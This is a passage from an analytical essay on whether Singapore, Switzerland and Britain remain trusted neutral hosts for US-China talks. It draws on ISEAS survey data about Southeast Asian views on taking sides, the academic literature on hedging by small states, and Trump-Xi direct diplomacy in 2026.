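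The two governments continued their own talks despite the accusation. Scott Bessent met He Lifeng in New York less than two weeks later, and Xi went to the White House the same week. This gives some support to the tolerance view, at least when leaders want a meeting for other reasons.

Singapore has not held another exchange since the accusation, so the accusation's effect there is unknown. If Alibaba is missing from the next list of contributors, outsiders will have trouble telling why. American guests may have objected, Singapore may have decided not to invite the company, or Beijing may have refused permission to travel. Only the last two would appear in Singapore's correspondence, and only a decision by Singapore would mean that it had lost some control of its guest list under pressure.

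### Surveys on being forced to choose

The best-known surveys of pressure to take sides come from the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. The 2026 edition of *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus et al., 2026) surveyed 2,008 people online between 5 January and 20 February. Respondents worked in government, business, research, civil society, the media and international organisations in the 11 member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The researchers selected people likely to be well informed, so the results do not represent the general public. The regional averages weight each country equally.

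Asked which side ASEAN should join if it were forced to, 52.0% chose China and 48.0% the United States. The year before, the United States had led by 52.3% to 47.7%. Singapore moved more than any other country in the survey:

| Respondents from | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Indonesia | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% |
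| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| ASEAN average | 47.7% | 52.0% |

The average included Timor-Leste for the first time in 2026. Without it, China's share would have been 51.4%. Singapore alone accounts for about half of the rise since 2025, and its result is based on 246 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but Singapore's result changed by 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A different mix of respondents could still explain some of the change.

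The survey opened just over three weeks after Singapore signed Pax Silica, and informed Singaporeans had moved sharply away from siding with the United States. This makes it harder to treat the signing as a choice of side. The share expecting relations with the United States to get worse under Trump also rose, from 18.6% to 43.5%. *When Singapore starts to worry about Washington*, an article about these results, attributes the change to discomfort with a less predictable America rather than to Singapore turning against it.

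Only 6.3% of respondents across the region, and 1.6% in Singapore, thought that ASEAN had to pick a side because neutrality was impractical. Most respondents wanted ASEAN to become more united and resilient. More trusted the United States (44.0%) than China (39.8%), even though more would side with China if forced to choose. Joanne Lin, who coordinates the survey, writes in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* that the region still prefers not to take sides but finds this harder to sustain.

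These numbers measure public opinion in a host country, and nobody has published a similar survey of the American and Chinese officials who decide whether to send a delegation. Beijing could lose trust in Singapore as a host even as Singaporeans grew fonder of China. The results do suggest that a Singaporean government would face resistance at home if it limited the exchange to participants aligned with the United States.

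### Hedging and its critics

Scholars of Southeast Asia call this behaviour hedging. *The Essence of Hedging* (Kuik, 2008) uses Malaysia and Singapore to describe it as pursuing policies that offset one another, so that a small state is not ruined if it misjudges which power will prevail. Singapore, for example, lets American warships and aircraft use its bases, while its largest trading partner is China. The concept has since spread to Europe. *Strategic Choices for Switzerland in the US-China Competition* (2023) puts Swiss foreign policy firmly in the "hedging zone", despite Switzerland's formal neutrality.

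Turobov, who with colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, finds that ASEAN works with Washington on compatible AI standards, engages with Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative and builds practical skills with India. It takes part in each without adopting any of them as its own framework. In Turobov's view, Western governments mistake this for indecision. Lin and Martinus (2026) similarly describe the region as wanting to "keep all options open".

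Lim and Cooper (2015) argue in *Reassessing Hedging* that the term "hedging" is used too broadly. Almost every state trades with both powers, and because this requires no sacrifice, it reveals little about a state's strategy. They reserve the term for states that deliberately leave it unclear how far they share a great power's security interests. By this stricter definition, running a scientific exchange hardly counts as hedging, because neither Washington nor Beijing has penalized Singapore for it. It would count if one of them objected and Singapore went ahead anyway.

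*Shrinking Room for Hedging* (Korolev, 2019) argues that smaller states lose their freedom to hedge as rivalry between great powers intensifies. Pax Silica's growth from seven signatories to 25 in eight months is only weak evidence for this, because almost any state can join without giving anything up. Several of the new members kept close ties with China, and the two great powers were themselves getting on better by the autumn of 2026.

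Hedging works by keeping a state's position somewhat unclear, but Kydd's models imply that the parties believe a go-between only when they know what it wants. This tension matters little to a host that convenes technical meetings, but it will matter more to Singapore now that it makes its own proposals, since each one gives both powers reason to ask whose interests it serves.

In September 2026, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to write a strict form of neutrality into the constitution. Mavris (2026) reports in *Neutrality as a strategy* that policy therefore stays as it was. The initiative would have made Switzerland's position clearer by barring it from joining most sanctions against countries at war unless the United Nations had imposed them. The government is still free to follow the EU on sanctions again, and Beijing cannot be sure whether it would do so in a dispute over Taiwan or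 chips. The historian Stadler (2025) argues in *Does neutrality promote peace?* that good offices can succeed without neutrality, which fits the British and Singaporean records.

### When the rivals stop needing a host

A host can also lose its role while keeping the rivals' trust, if they start talking directly. This best explains Switzerland's record. Neither government is known to have complained about holding AI talks in Geneva, and both returned there for trade talks before they began meeting at home.

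The first two signs in the test don't show whether rivals distrust a host or no longer need it, since the rivals stay away in either case. Their next step is more informative. Rivals that distrust the host will look for another third country or stop meeting, while rivals that no longer need it will meet in one of their own countries, as Trump and Xi did three times in 2026.

Some kinds of host remain useful despite direct talks. The second Singapore exchange opened within days of the Beijing summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue, and scientists and companies from both countries still came. Most of them had no place in the official dialogue. Better relations may even help such meetings by making it safer for companies to send people.

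The direct channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and they have not settled their disputes over chips and export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could all strain the relationship.

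If it does break down, the two governments will again need to meet somewhere other than Washington or Beijing. Their choice would test the hosts better than anything since 2023, because the location would matter. A return to Geneva would suggest that the city had only been idle. If China refused to meet in London or Singapore, both of which it had accepted before they signed Pax Silica, that would be the first solid evidence that aligning with one rival makes a state less acceptable to the other as a host.
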